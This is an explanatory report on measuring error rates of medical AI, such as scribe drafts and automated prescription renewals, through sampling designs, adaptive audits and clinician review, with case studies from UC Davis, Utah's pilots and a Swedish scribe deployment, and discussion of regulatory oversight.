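Tuned prediction-powered inference and proportional sampling have the same variance because they use the same information. The tuned estimate adjusts for a sample that happens to contain too many or too few flags, while proportional sampling prevents the imbalance. Once the clinic has divided its sample by flag, a further correction based on the flag does not reduce the variance any more.

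Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found much the same with real data in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They used human judgments of chatbot answers and of whether cited sources supported an answer, and grouped the items into ten bands by automatic score. Sampling from each band in proportion to its size reduced the error substantially. The best possible linear correction then reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%.

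Unequal division was less dependable. For 19 question-answering systems, Liu and colleagues assigned more labels to the bands where the judge appeared less certain. Compared with proportional sampling, the mean squared error ranged from 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher. In the worst case, the rule cut the top band's labels from 25 to five because the judge was almost certain about the answers there, but humans rejected nearly a quarter of them. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with proportional sampling.

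A clinic could make the same mistake by trusting that unflagged claims are correct. If it gave 250 labels to flagged claims and 50 to unflagged ones, the variance of its estimate would be 19% higher than with a simple random sample. An equal division cuts the variance by 54% in the example, where the checker catches 80% of the errors. If the checker caught only half of them, an equal division would have no advantage over a random sample, but giving 94 labels to flagged claims and 206 to unflagged ones would still cut the variance by 23%. A clinic that doesn't yet know its checker's sensitivity should therefore give more of its labels to unflagged claims.

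A pilot can help set the division of checks between flagged and unflagged records, but it has to be large enough. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a study of records that an AI had labelled, used a first round of human checks to decide where to send the second. One pilot of 350 records found 62 missed cases and eight false positives, so all the second-round checks went to unflagged records. In a simulation where false positives caused most of the bias, 400 checks were too few to show this, and the second round was split between both groups. With 1,500 checks, the second round correctly went to the flagged group.

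### Why physicians must read unflagged claims

If physicians read only flagged claims, they would confirm about a quarter of them as errors and correctly conclude that 1.6% of all claims are both wrong and flagged. But they couldn't estimate how many errors the checker had missed. For that, they also need to read claims the checker passed, even though a sample of 206 would contain only about one error on average.

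That 1.6% does not count the errors the checker missed. The total error rate would be 2% if the checker's sensitivity is 80%, but 6.4% if it is 25%. The confirmed flags would look the same in both cases, so the clinic can tell which case applies only by having someone read unflagged claims or by planting errors to measure the checker's sensitivity.

The unflagged sample also determines how much the clinic can say about its corrected notes. If clinicians checked every flag and fixed every real error they found, the 1,200 wrong claims that were never flagged would remain. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of unflagged claims are wrong, physicians would have to check 299 of them, the same number as for notes, and find no errors. At the true error rate of 0.43%, they would have only a 28% chance of finding none.

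The 1.0-point margin in the table is less dependable than it looks because there are so few errors among unflagged claims. There is a 41% chance that the 206 unflagged claims will include no errors, and the textbook formula would then give that group a margin of error of zero. If physicians find one error, the exact interval for the group extends up to 2.7%, so missed errors could still make up 2.5% of all claims. The clinic can report errors in flagged and unflagged claims separately, each as a share of all claims with its own exact interval. With 23 errors among the 94 flagged claims, errors in flagged claims would make up between about 1.1% and 2.2% of all claims.

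The clinic must also use the weights, or its estimates will be wrong. Physicians would find about 24 errors in the 300 claims, so the error rate would appear to be 8% instead of 2%. The checker would have flagged about 23 of those errors, so its sensitivity would appear to be 96%. Its specificity would appear to be 74%, because the sample contains so many false alarms.

Reviewing some patients more often than others can bias estimates of accuracy, a problem medical researchers call partial verification bias. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) simulated it for software that searches health records for patients with a condition. Reviewers checked every patient the software identified but only a sample of the rest. Ignoring this difference substantially biased the measured accuracy, although positive predictive value was unaffected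 because every positive was reviewed. Weighting patients to account for their chance of review removed nearly all of the bias.

### When physicians make mistakes

All of these methods treat the physicians' verdicts as correct, so physicians' errors distort their results as they would those of a simple sample. If 2% of claims are wrong, and physicians catch 80% of wrong claims and wrongly fault 1% of correct ones, both prediction-powered inference and the divided sample will converge on an error rate of 2.6%.

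Dividing the sample by flag increases the effect of some of these mistakes on the estimate. Each error among the 206 unflagged claims represents 0.45% of all claims, compared with 0.07% for each error among the 94 flagged ones. Physicians who wrongly fault 1% of correct claims would report about two false errors among the unflagged claims, which alone would add 0.9 percentage points to the estimate. A second physician should therefore check every unflagged claim that the first one marks as wrong.

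Bedi and colleagues show that whether a statistical guarantee holds can depend on which clinician labels the errors. They used labelled documents to set the thresholds at which their software flags possible errors, so that the expected loss from missed errors would stay below a chosen limit. This method is called conformal calibration. They then compared the flags with two clinicians' labels on 46 documents. The software flagged 88% of the sentences that the clinicians considered hallucinated. For omissions from visit notes, however, the measured loss was 6.7% according to one clinician and 21.0% according to the other.

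### Audits that can stop at any time

Reviewers looking for a group of notes with an unusually high error rate tend to follow leads. After finding two bad notes from consultations with an interpreter, they will want to read more notes from such consultations, and they may stop once they feel sure. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid when reviewers work this way. If they recalculate a p-value after every note and stop as soon as it falls below 0.05, they will eventually find a "significant" problem even in a good system.

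*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that lets reviewers choose each case based on earlier results and stop at any time. The starting hypothesis is that the system meets a minimum accuracy in every group above a certain size. The auditor bets against this hypothesis, beginning with a stake of 1.

Suppose the minimum accuracy is 83%, and the auditor bets that the chosen group's accuracy is only 63%. Each case multiplies the stake by the probability of its result under the auditor's figure, divided by its probability under the minimum. An error multiplies the stake by 0.37 / 0.17, or 2.18, and a correct result multiplies it by 0.63 / 0.83, or 0.76. If the group's true accuracy is 83%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. If the true accuracy is 58%, the stake typically reaches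 20 after about 18 cases.

The auditor declares a failure if the stake reaches 20. If the bet is fair or unfavourable, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how the auditor chooses cases or when they stop. This limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, as an ordinary test does, but without a fixed sample size.

A second bet determines whether the system passes the audit. It starts from the hypothesis that the auditor's search will find a failing group within a set number of cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject this hypothesis before the auditor has used that many cases, because the search might still succeed. The auditor then bets that the suspected groups do meet the minimum, and the system passes if this second stake reaches 20.

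They tried the method on software that extracts social information from clinical notes, such as housing problems, substance use and safety concerns. Experts had already annotated 81 notes for 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The software agreed with the experts on 88% of these overall, but on only 58% of decisions about whether a patient was high priority and 68% of decisions about the patient's contacts. Eleven categories were below the minimum of 83%.

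The automated auditor started without data on how the categories had performed. It made 20 random comparisons, learned from the text which kinds of item tended to be wrong, and increasingly chose those. It sampled less accurate categories more often (a rank correlation of −0.84). Apart from an auditor told in advance which categories were weak, the version that adjusted its bets as it learned, and allowed for a slow start, detected the failure most often and with the fewest labels. In a separate test on science questions with simulated failures, an auditor given the failing group needed only 15 to 25 cases.

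The test on clinical notes replayed existing annotations in 40 simulated audits, so it doesn't show how well physicians would search for failures themselves. The method also can't estimate the overall error rate, because it deliberately seeks out bad cases. Passing the audit means little if the search was weak. In the simulations, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed systems that had a failing group. Zhou and colleagues warn against treating such a pass as proof that a system is reliable.

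### A procedure for a hospital

A hospital with a checker and a few dozen physician hours a month could combine these methods as follows.

1. Before anyone sees a verdict, write down which notes the audit covers, what counts as an error, how the software splits notes into claims, and which versions of the scribe and checker are in use.
2. Run the checker on every draft and save the flags. Clinicians see the flags when they sign, about two per note in the example, and correct the real errors. The audit uses the original drafts, so these corrections don't change the measured rate.
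3. Draw about 100 flagged and 200 unflagged claims at random. When 300 claims come from 10,000 notes, nearly all of them will be from different notes, so clustering will have little effect.
4. Mix the claims and hide the flags from the physicians. At the 2.4 minutes per label that VeriFact's clinicians needed, 300 claims would take 12 hours, or somewhat longer because each claim means opening a new record. A second physician judges every claim marked as wrong, plus a random selection of those marked as correct.
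5. Calculate the weighted error rate, and report the flagged and unflagged contributions with exact intervals. Report the raw flag rate separately, labelled as a count of flags.
6. Plant known errors to measure how many the physicians and the checker find. At an error rate of 2%, physicians would have to label about 2,500 random claims to find 50 natural errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends planting errors when natural ones are this rare, in cases that reviewers have otherwise verified, and counting false alarms as well as misses.
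7. Have physicians read about 100 randomly chosen notes in full against their transcripts to look for omissions, which a sample of claims can't reveal. At 23 minutes a note, this takes 38 hours. If 15% of notes lack an important fact and the physicians notice every omission, the margin of error is 7 points. They will miss some, so the planted errors should include omissions.
8. Search for weak specialties, languages or note types with a separate adaptive audit. Keep its results out of the overall error rate.
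9. After the first month, use the results to adjust the division between flagged and unflagged claims. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for planning the number of labels when a hospital prefers that method.

The hospital can narrow the interval by combining several months' samples, weighting each month by its number of claims, as long as it reports the result as an estimate for the whole period. Combining three months would reduce the 1.0-point margin to about 0.6 points. If the hospital adopts a new version of the scribe, it needs new labels. If only the checker changes, the old labels still apply to the old notes, but the hospital has to measure the new checker's misses and false alarms before relying on its flags.

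## What deployed services and regulators do

Hospitals and companies that already use AI with patients mostly rely on clinicians to catch errors as they work, and occasionally review a sample of the AI's outputs. Regulators have largely accepted this arrangement, though some physicians and legal scholars doubt that it protects patients.

### A scribe pilot at UC Davis

In the pilot described earlier, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an ambient scribe for two months in 2024 and rated 356 of its 7,545 drafts. Taylor and colleagues report that 94.7% of the rated notes were free from significant errors, but this figure depends heavily on which errors count as significant.

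The physicians scored each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if nobody corrected it). A note failed only if it contained an error scored 4 or 5, and 19 notes failed. Of the 356 notes, 242 (68%) had a perfect quality score. The errors scored 3 included a false statement that a patient was on methadone, and those scored 2 included recording a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. Physicians gave 36 scores of 3, so lowering the cutoff by one point could have raised the number of failed notes from 19 to as many as 55, or 15% of the sample.

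The 19 notes with a potentially serious error are 5.3% of those rated. At the same rate, the 7,189 unrated drafts would contain about 384 more (exact 95% confidence interval roughly 230 to 590). The reviewers could not identify any of these. Because the ratings covered drafts, the treating physicians may have corrected many of the errors before signing.

That projection requires a random sample, which the pilot didn't have. Its physicians were volunteers and early adopters, and their use of the scribe varied far more than the number of ratings they gave. Each produced between 10 and 809 notes, but the median physician gave 11 ratings. If the heaviest user also gave 11, that physician produced 10.7% of the notes but 3% of the ratings. The pilot's error rate would then be too high if the scribe worked best for its heaviest users, and too low if it worked worst for them. Weighting each physician's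 ratings by the number of notes that physician produced would correct this imbalance, but not the bias from relying on volunteers.

Because the physicians rated notes from their own visits, they may notice mistakes that an outside reviewer couldn't confirm from the transcript. But they were working largely from memory, and nobody gave a second opinion. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies use several reviewers and compare the notes with recorded transcripts. The figure of 384 is best read as an illustration of how many serious errors can remain in unread notes even when the percentage looks reassuring.

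### Utah's prescription renewals

A clinician still has to approve an ambient scribe's draft. Utah is testing services in which the AI may eventually act without that approval, so the rules for reviewing its decisions matter more there.

Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI service called Doctronic, which operates under a temporary waiver of state licensing rules. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), it covers about 190 medicines and charges $4. The company's proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), describes these steps:

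1. The patient verifies their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software reads the name, medicine and dose, and searches a national prescription database for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and whether there are side effects or other medicines that might interact with it.
4. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician if, for example, the database shows a different dose.

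The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases of review. In the first, a physician approves every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, physicians review renewals soon after the AI issues them. In the third, they check only a random sample. According to Healthesystems, the first phase covers 250 patients and the second covers 1,000.

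Published accounts differ on how to count the first 250 cases that physicians review. Healthesystems describes the first 250 patients in the whole service, whereas Nonalgorithmic describes the first 250 requests in each group of medicines. If 250 requests were spread evenly over 190 medicines, physicians would see most medicines only once or twice before the review loosened. Counting by group gives physicians a much better chance of noticing a problem with one type of medicine.

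The state's medical licensing board objected to the pilot. Its head told Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that the board had learned of it from the news. In a letter that 11 of the 14 members signed, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, because without one patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot, saying that physicians were still reviewing every refill. That review is a safeguard only if physicians catch the AI's mistakes, and the planted-error experiments give reason to doubt that they do.

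### What the renewal figures show

By the end of September, Doctronic had received 2,317 refill requests, and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them. Nonalgorithmic reports these figures from data the company gave the state, which journalists obtained. The company says that its AI agreed with physicians in 97% of cases and that there were no adverse events.

The overall agreement rate has the same weakness here as in the studies of automated checkers. If physicians would have refused 21 of 700 requests, an AI that accepted all 700 would still agree with them 97% of the time. The state's agreement with Doctronic guards against this by requiring separate monthly figures for acceptances and denials. From those figures and the number of cases behind each, the state can work out how many unsafe requests the AI accepted.

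In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, there were safety concerns and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. Nonalgorithmic doesn't give the total reviewed. If all 13 came from the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, the rate was above 2%, and at that rate an unsupervised service would issue more than 200 such renewals in every 10,000. The absence of adverse events is weak evidence about this risk, because physicians may have stopped the 13 renewals before they reached a pharmacy.

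An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that the company had used a published risk scale to analyze the disagreements and placed none above "minor-to-moderate risk". The company was therefore assessing its own errors, but the state has since begun its own review with ten volunteer clinicians.

Physicians who review a renewal may also miss what the AI misses. Nonalgorithmic cites an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Jaiswal and colleagues, who found nothing in the public documents to show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need regular blood tests. If the reviewing physician has only the data the AI had, both can approve a renewal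 that a blood test would have ruled out.

### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah added three more pilots, for acne treatment, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Nolla Health's acne service can start new prescriptions, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

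The table applies the exact form of the rule of three to both services. It assumes that reviewers would catch any error but find none, that each patient counts as one decision, and that the weekly sample contains 20 patients, a number chosen for illustration.

| Stage | Patients reviewed | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Chance of missing every 1-in-100 error | Chance of missing every 1-in-1,000 error |
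|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acne, before sending | 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 90% |
| Acne, afterwards | 400 | 0.7% | 2% | 67% |
| Acne, one weekly sample | 20 | 14% | 82% | 98% |
| Renewals, before sending | 250 | 1.2% | 8% | 78% |
| Renewals, afterwards | 1,000 | 0.3% | Under 1% | 37% |

Having a physician approve prescriptions in advance protects each of the 100 acne patients. But 100 cases without a mistake are weak evidence that the AI is ready for less supervision. An AI that chose the wrong treatment for one patient in 100 would have a better than one-in-three chance of making no mistakes in those cases. Reviewing the next 400 cases would almost certainly reveal the problem, but some of those patients might already have started the wrong treatment.

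Utah asks for fewer reviews of an AI that starts treatment than of one that continues a treatment a clinician has already chosen. The acne pilot's short list of skin treatments may justify this, since a wrong acne cream will usually do less harm than a wrong heart medicine. But with fewer reviews, the acne pilot's early stages can't rule out errors as rare as the renewal pilot can.

Patients who sign up in the first weeks of a service may be younger, healthier or more comfortable with technology than those who come later, so even 500 decisions without an error don't give a reliable upper limit on the error rate for the next 5,000. Only the weekly sample reflects later changes in patients and software, and it can support a projection only if it is random.

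A weekly sample of 20 decisions is too small to measure a low error rate, but it can reveal a large increase. Suppose physicians review 80 decisions over four weeks and investigate if they find three or more errors. With a true error rate of 1%, they would raise a false alarm in about 5% of four-week periods. If the rate rose to 5%, they would detect the change within four weeks 77% of the time. If it rose only to 2%, they would miss the change in that period 78% of the time.

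The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's acne agreement, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows the company to share data with outside auditors vetted by the state so that they can validate its statistics, provided it removes patients' identities from individual records. Auditors who receive the physicians' verdicts could recalculate the error rates. To find errors that the physicians missed, they would also need the photographs and answers behind each decision.

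### Watching every note through clinicians' edits

Some services collect data on every output without having anyone judge its accuracy. The largest published example comes from Capio Ramsay Santé, a Swedish healthcare provider that uses a scribe made by Tandem Health. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, analyzed how long 1,295 clinicians spent editing the scribe's drafts between April 2024 and October 2025.

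The median time between the first and last edit was 93 seconds. It hardly changed with experience, at 84.0 seconds in a clinician's first two months and 84.5 seconds afterwards. Clinicians spent 55% less time editing notes of telephone calls than notes of in-person visits, and about twice as long when they worked on a phone or tablet.

None of these times measures error. Sanmark and colleagues could not tell whether an edit corrected a clinical mistake or changed the style, and they did not assess the notes' accuracy. Telephone notes may have taken less time to edit because the drafts were better, because they were shorter, or because clinicians read them less carefully. Less careful reading would matter because Fox and colleagues found that scribes sometimes invent physical examinations for telephone calls.

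The 236,153 notes in the title also include only drafts with recorded edits. The scribe had produced 376,596 drafts, and the researchers excluded 138,196 with no recorded edits and 2,247 whose editing time exceeded three hours. The unedited drafts were 36.7% of the total, although the paper elsewhere gives the share as about 42%. Users said that some clinicians accepted the draft as it was, some edited it after moving it to the patient's record, and some discarded it and wrote their own, so a draft with no recorded edits could have been flawless, unread or useless.

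The researchers could learn more from edits if they had the text of both versions. When a clinician changes one 500 mg tablet to two, the draft was probably wrong, and software could count such changes across every note. The count would include only the errors that clinicians corrected. In the sore-throat note from the first section, a clinician might fix only the paracetamol dose and overlook the invented examination, so the software would count one error instead of three.

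The number of corrections also depends on how carefully clinicians read. Suppose 500 of 10,000 drafts are faulty each month. If clinicians correct a third of the faulty drafts in June, the log will contain about 167 corrected notes, or 1.7% of the total. If they correct half in July, it will contain 250. The scribe would seem to have become much worse, though only the clinicians' attention had changed. If clinicians were tired and corrected fewer faulty drafts, the scribe would seem to have improved. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes because a rise in unedited notes may be an early sign that clinicians have stopped checking.

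To learn what the edits miss, a hospital has to review notes that nobody edited, just as physicians have to read claims that an automated checker didn't flag. If reviewers compared a random 300 of the 138,196 unedited drafts with their transcripts and found no errors, up to 1% of the drafts, or about 1,400, could still contain errors. The scribe used at Capio doesn't store audio, so reviewers there couldn't check the transcripts against what patients said.

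Sanmark and colleagues mention monthly audits that check the scribe for hallucinations and omissions. These are closer to the reviews that patients and hospitals need, but the paper does not give their method or results.

Three of the paper's six authors work for Tandem Health, including its chief executive, and the lead author is married to one of the three. The paper states that a researcher without ties to the vendor performed all the statistical analyses, but its contributions list also credits a Tandem employee with formal analysis. These ties matter most for the study's main question, which was whether the scribe saved time. The study left accuracy to future research.

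Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a continuous monitoring system that tries to judge each output of an AI tool for detecting bleeding in the brain. Five other models analyze the same scan, and the system warns the radiologist when too few of their results match the tool's. It needs no access to the tool's inner workings, so a hospital can use it on a commercial product. According to Stanford HAI, most radiology monitoring still consists of retrospective reviews of small, hand-labelled samples.

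Agreement among the models indicates confidence but doesn't prove accuracy. If all six misread an unusual scan in the same way, the system gives no warning. The system also answers only one question about each image. A similar check of clinical text would need an answer for every claim, plus a separate way to find omissions.

### What regulators require

Regulators mostly require or encourage review by a clinician. Toro-Tobon (2026) writes in *Clinician in the loop*, a critique in *The BMJ*, that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* in The Regulatory Review, current FDA guidance emphasizes that clinicians should be able to see the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgment.

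A rule that a clinician must review every output sets coverage at 100% but doesn't set a detection rate. A hospital could comply fully whether its clinicians caught nine errors in ten or one in ten, and the regulator would have no way under the rule to know which.

European law adds some safeguards. The scribe at Capio is a class I medical device under EU rules, whereas scribes in the United States generally don't count as medical devices, according to Sanmark and colleagues. The Capio scribe's makers had to carry out a formal risk assessment. The software makes clinicians wait through a review period before they can move a draft to the patient's record, which gives them time to read it but doesn't ensure that they do. Managers can see how often each site edits and transfers drafts.

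Utah is unusual in fixing how many cases physicians must review, but its conditions for reducing that review are less exact. Under the Department of Commerce's letter, the renewal pilot must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it can leave the first phase, but the letter doesn't name a maximum error rate. The agreement's reporting rules require excerpts from a random sample of cases each month but don't set the sample's size or a required accuracy for software that checks the AI's decisions. A company that wanted to replace some of the physicians' reviews with an automated audit would have no official standard to meet.

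The FDA is still considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Stanford HAI lists recommendations that Stanford scholars sent the agency in October 2026 in response to its request for feedback. The institute's brief on radiology proposes that policymakers consider requiring vendors to monitor their products after hospitals start using them.

### Sign-off or spot-checks

W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks regulators ask too much of the treating clinician. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025), he argues that physicians are poorly prepared to be the final safeguard. According to his law school's summary, he considers them often unavailable, ineffective or both. The Regulatory Review reports that, in the short term, he wants hospitals to give clinicians narrower duties and better training. In the long term, he wants regulators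 to test whether AI systems are safe when clinicians provide little supervision, and he wants experts to spot-check the systems or audit random samples once they are in use.

Price describes an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that worked well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A physician who signs off on one X-ray at a time would have little chance of recognizing this pattern, but an auditor who compared random samples from several hospitals would see the difference in error rates.

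Toro-Tobon argues that the approval rule moves responsibility for safety from the developer to the doctor. In the critique's example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the AI's answer may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor rejects it, they must document the reasons and reassure the patient, and they may be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

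This objection is stronger for diagnostic tools than for scribes. A clinician who finds an invented examination in a note knows that it never took place and takes no legal risk by deleting it. The bigger problem with scribes is time. The median of 93 seconds between first and last edit excludes any reading before the first edit, but it is a small fraction of the 23 minutes assumed earlier for comparing a whole note with its transcript. HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), a post on a health information forum, quotes a viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who believe that time pressure and automation bias often reduce such oversight to "superficial reviews and cursory approvals".

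Even cursory sign-off may correct more errors than spot-checks would. Suppose 500 of 10,000 drafts are faulty. If signing clinicians caught a third of them, the share that physicians caught in Biro and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, they would correct about 167 notes. Experts who audited a random 200 drafts would find about ten faulty ones. But the audit would let the hospital estimate the error rate, which sign-off can't do, and a second audit of signed notes would show how many errors the clinicians had missed. On these numbers, spot-checks are a good way to test whether sign-off works, but they would correct too few errors to replace it.

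The choice is different in the Utah pilots, where the AI is meant to act without a signature. A random sample would be the only routine human check, and any unsafe renewal outside it would go through unless the AI referred the case to a physician, or a patient or pharmacist asked for a review. Price's proposal therefore makes more sense for decisions already known to have a low error rate, or where software checks every case and sends doubtful cases to a physician.

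Spot-checks also need staff, and Price acknowledges that many smaller hospitals lack the people and expertise to test AI locally. In *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, Price writes that medical AI errors often go unnoticed and that health systems have no obvious way to share the ones they find, so one hospital's findings may not help others. A regulator that receives the same monthly figures from every site, as Utah does from each company, can more easily combine them.

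Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Comment* summarizes a proposal by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen for keeping clinicians involved. Under the proposal, oversight is real only when clinicians know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them, and can intervene. By the last condition, reviewing a prescription renewal after the patient has collected the medicine is weaker oversight than reviewing it before, even if the physician reads it just as carefully.

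A signature also makes someone answerable. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that when a physician wrongly renews a medicine, a named clinician with a license and an insurer is responsible. With Doctronic, responsibility is spread among the developer, the state, the pharmacy, the patient who accepted the terms, and a physician who may only have reviewed earlier cases. Utah has agreed not to discipline the physician named on a renewal merely for relying on the AI. The company's terms cap damages and require individual arbitration. The newer acne agreement forbids the company from limiting its liability for physical or medical harm that the AI's outputs cause.
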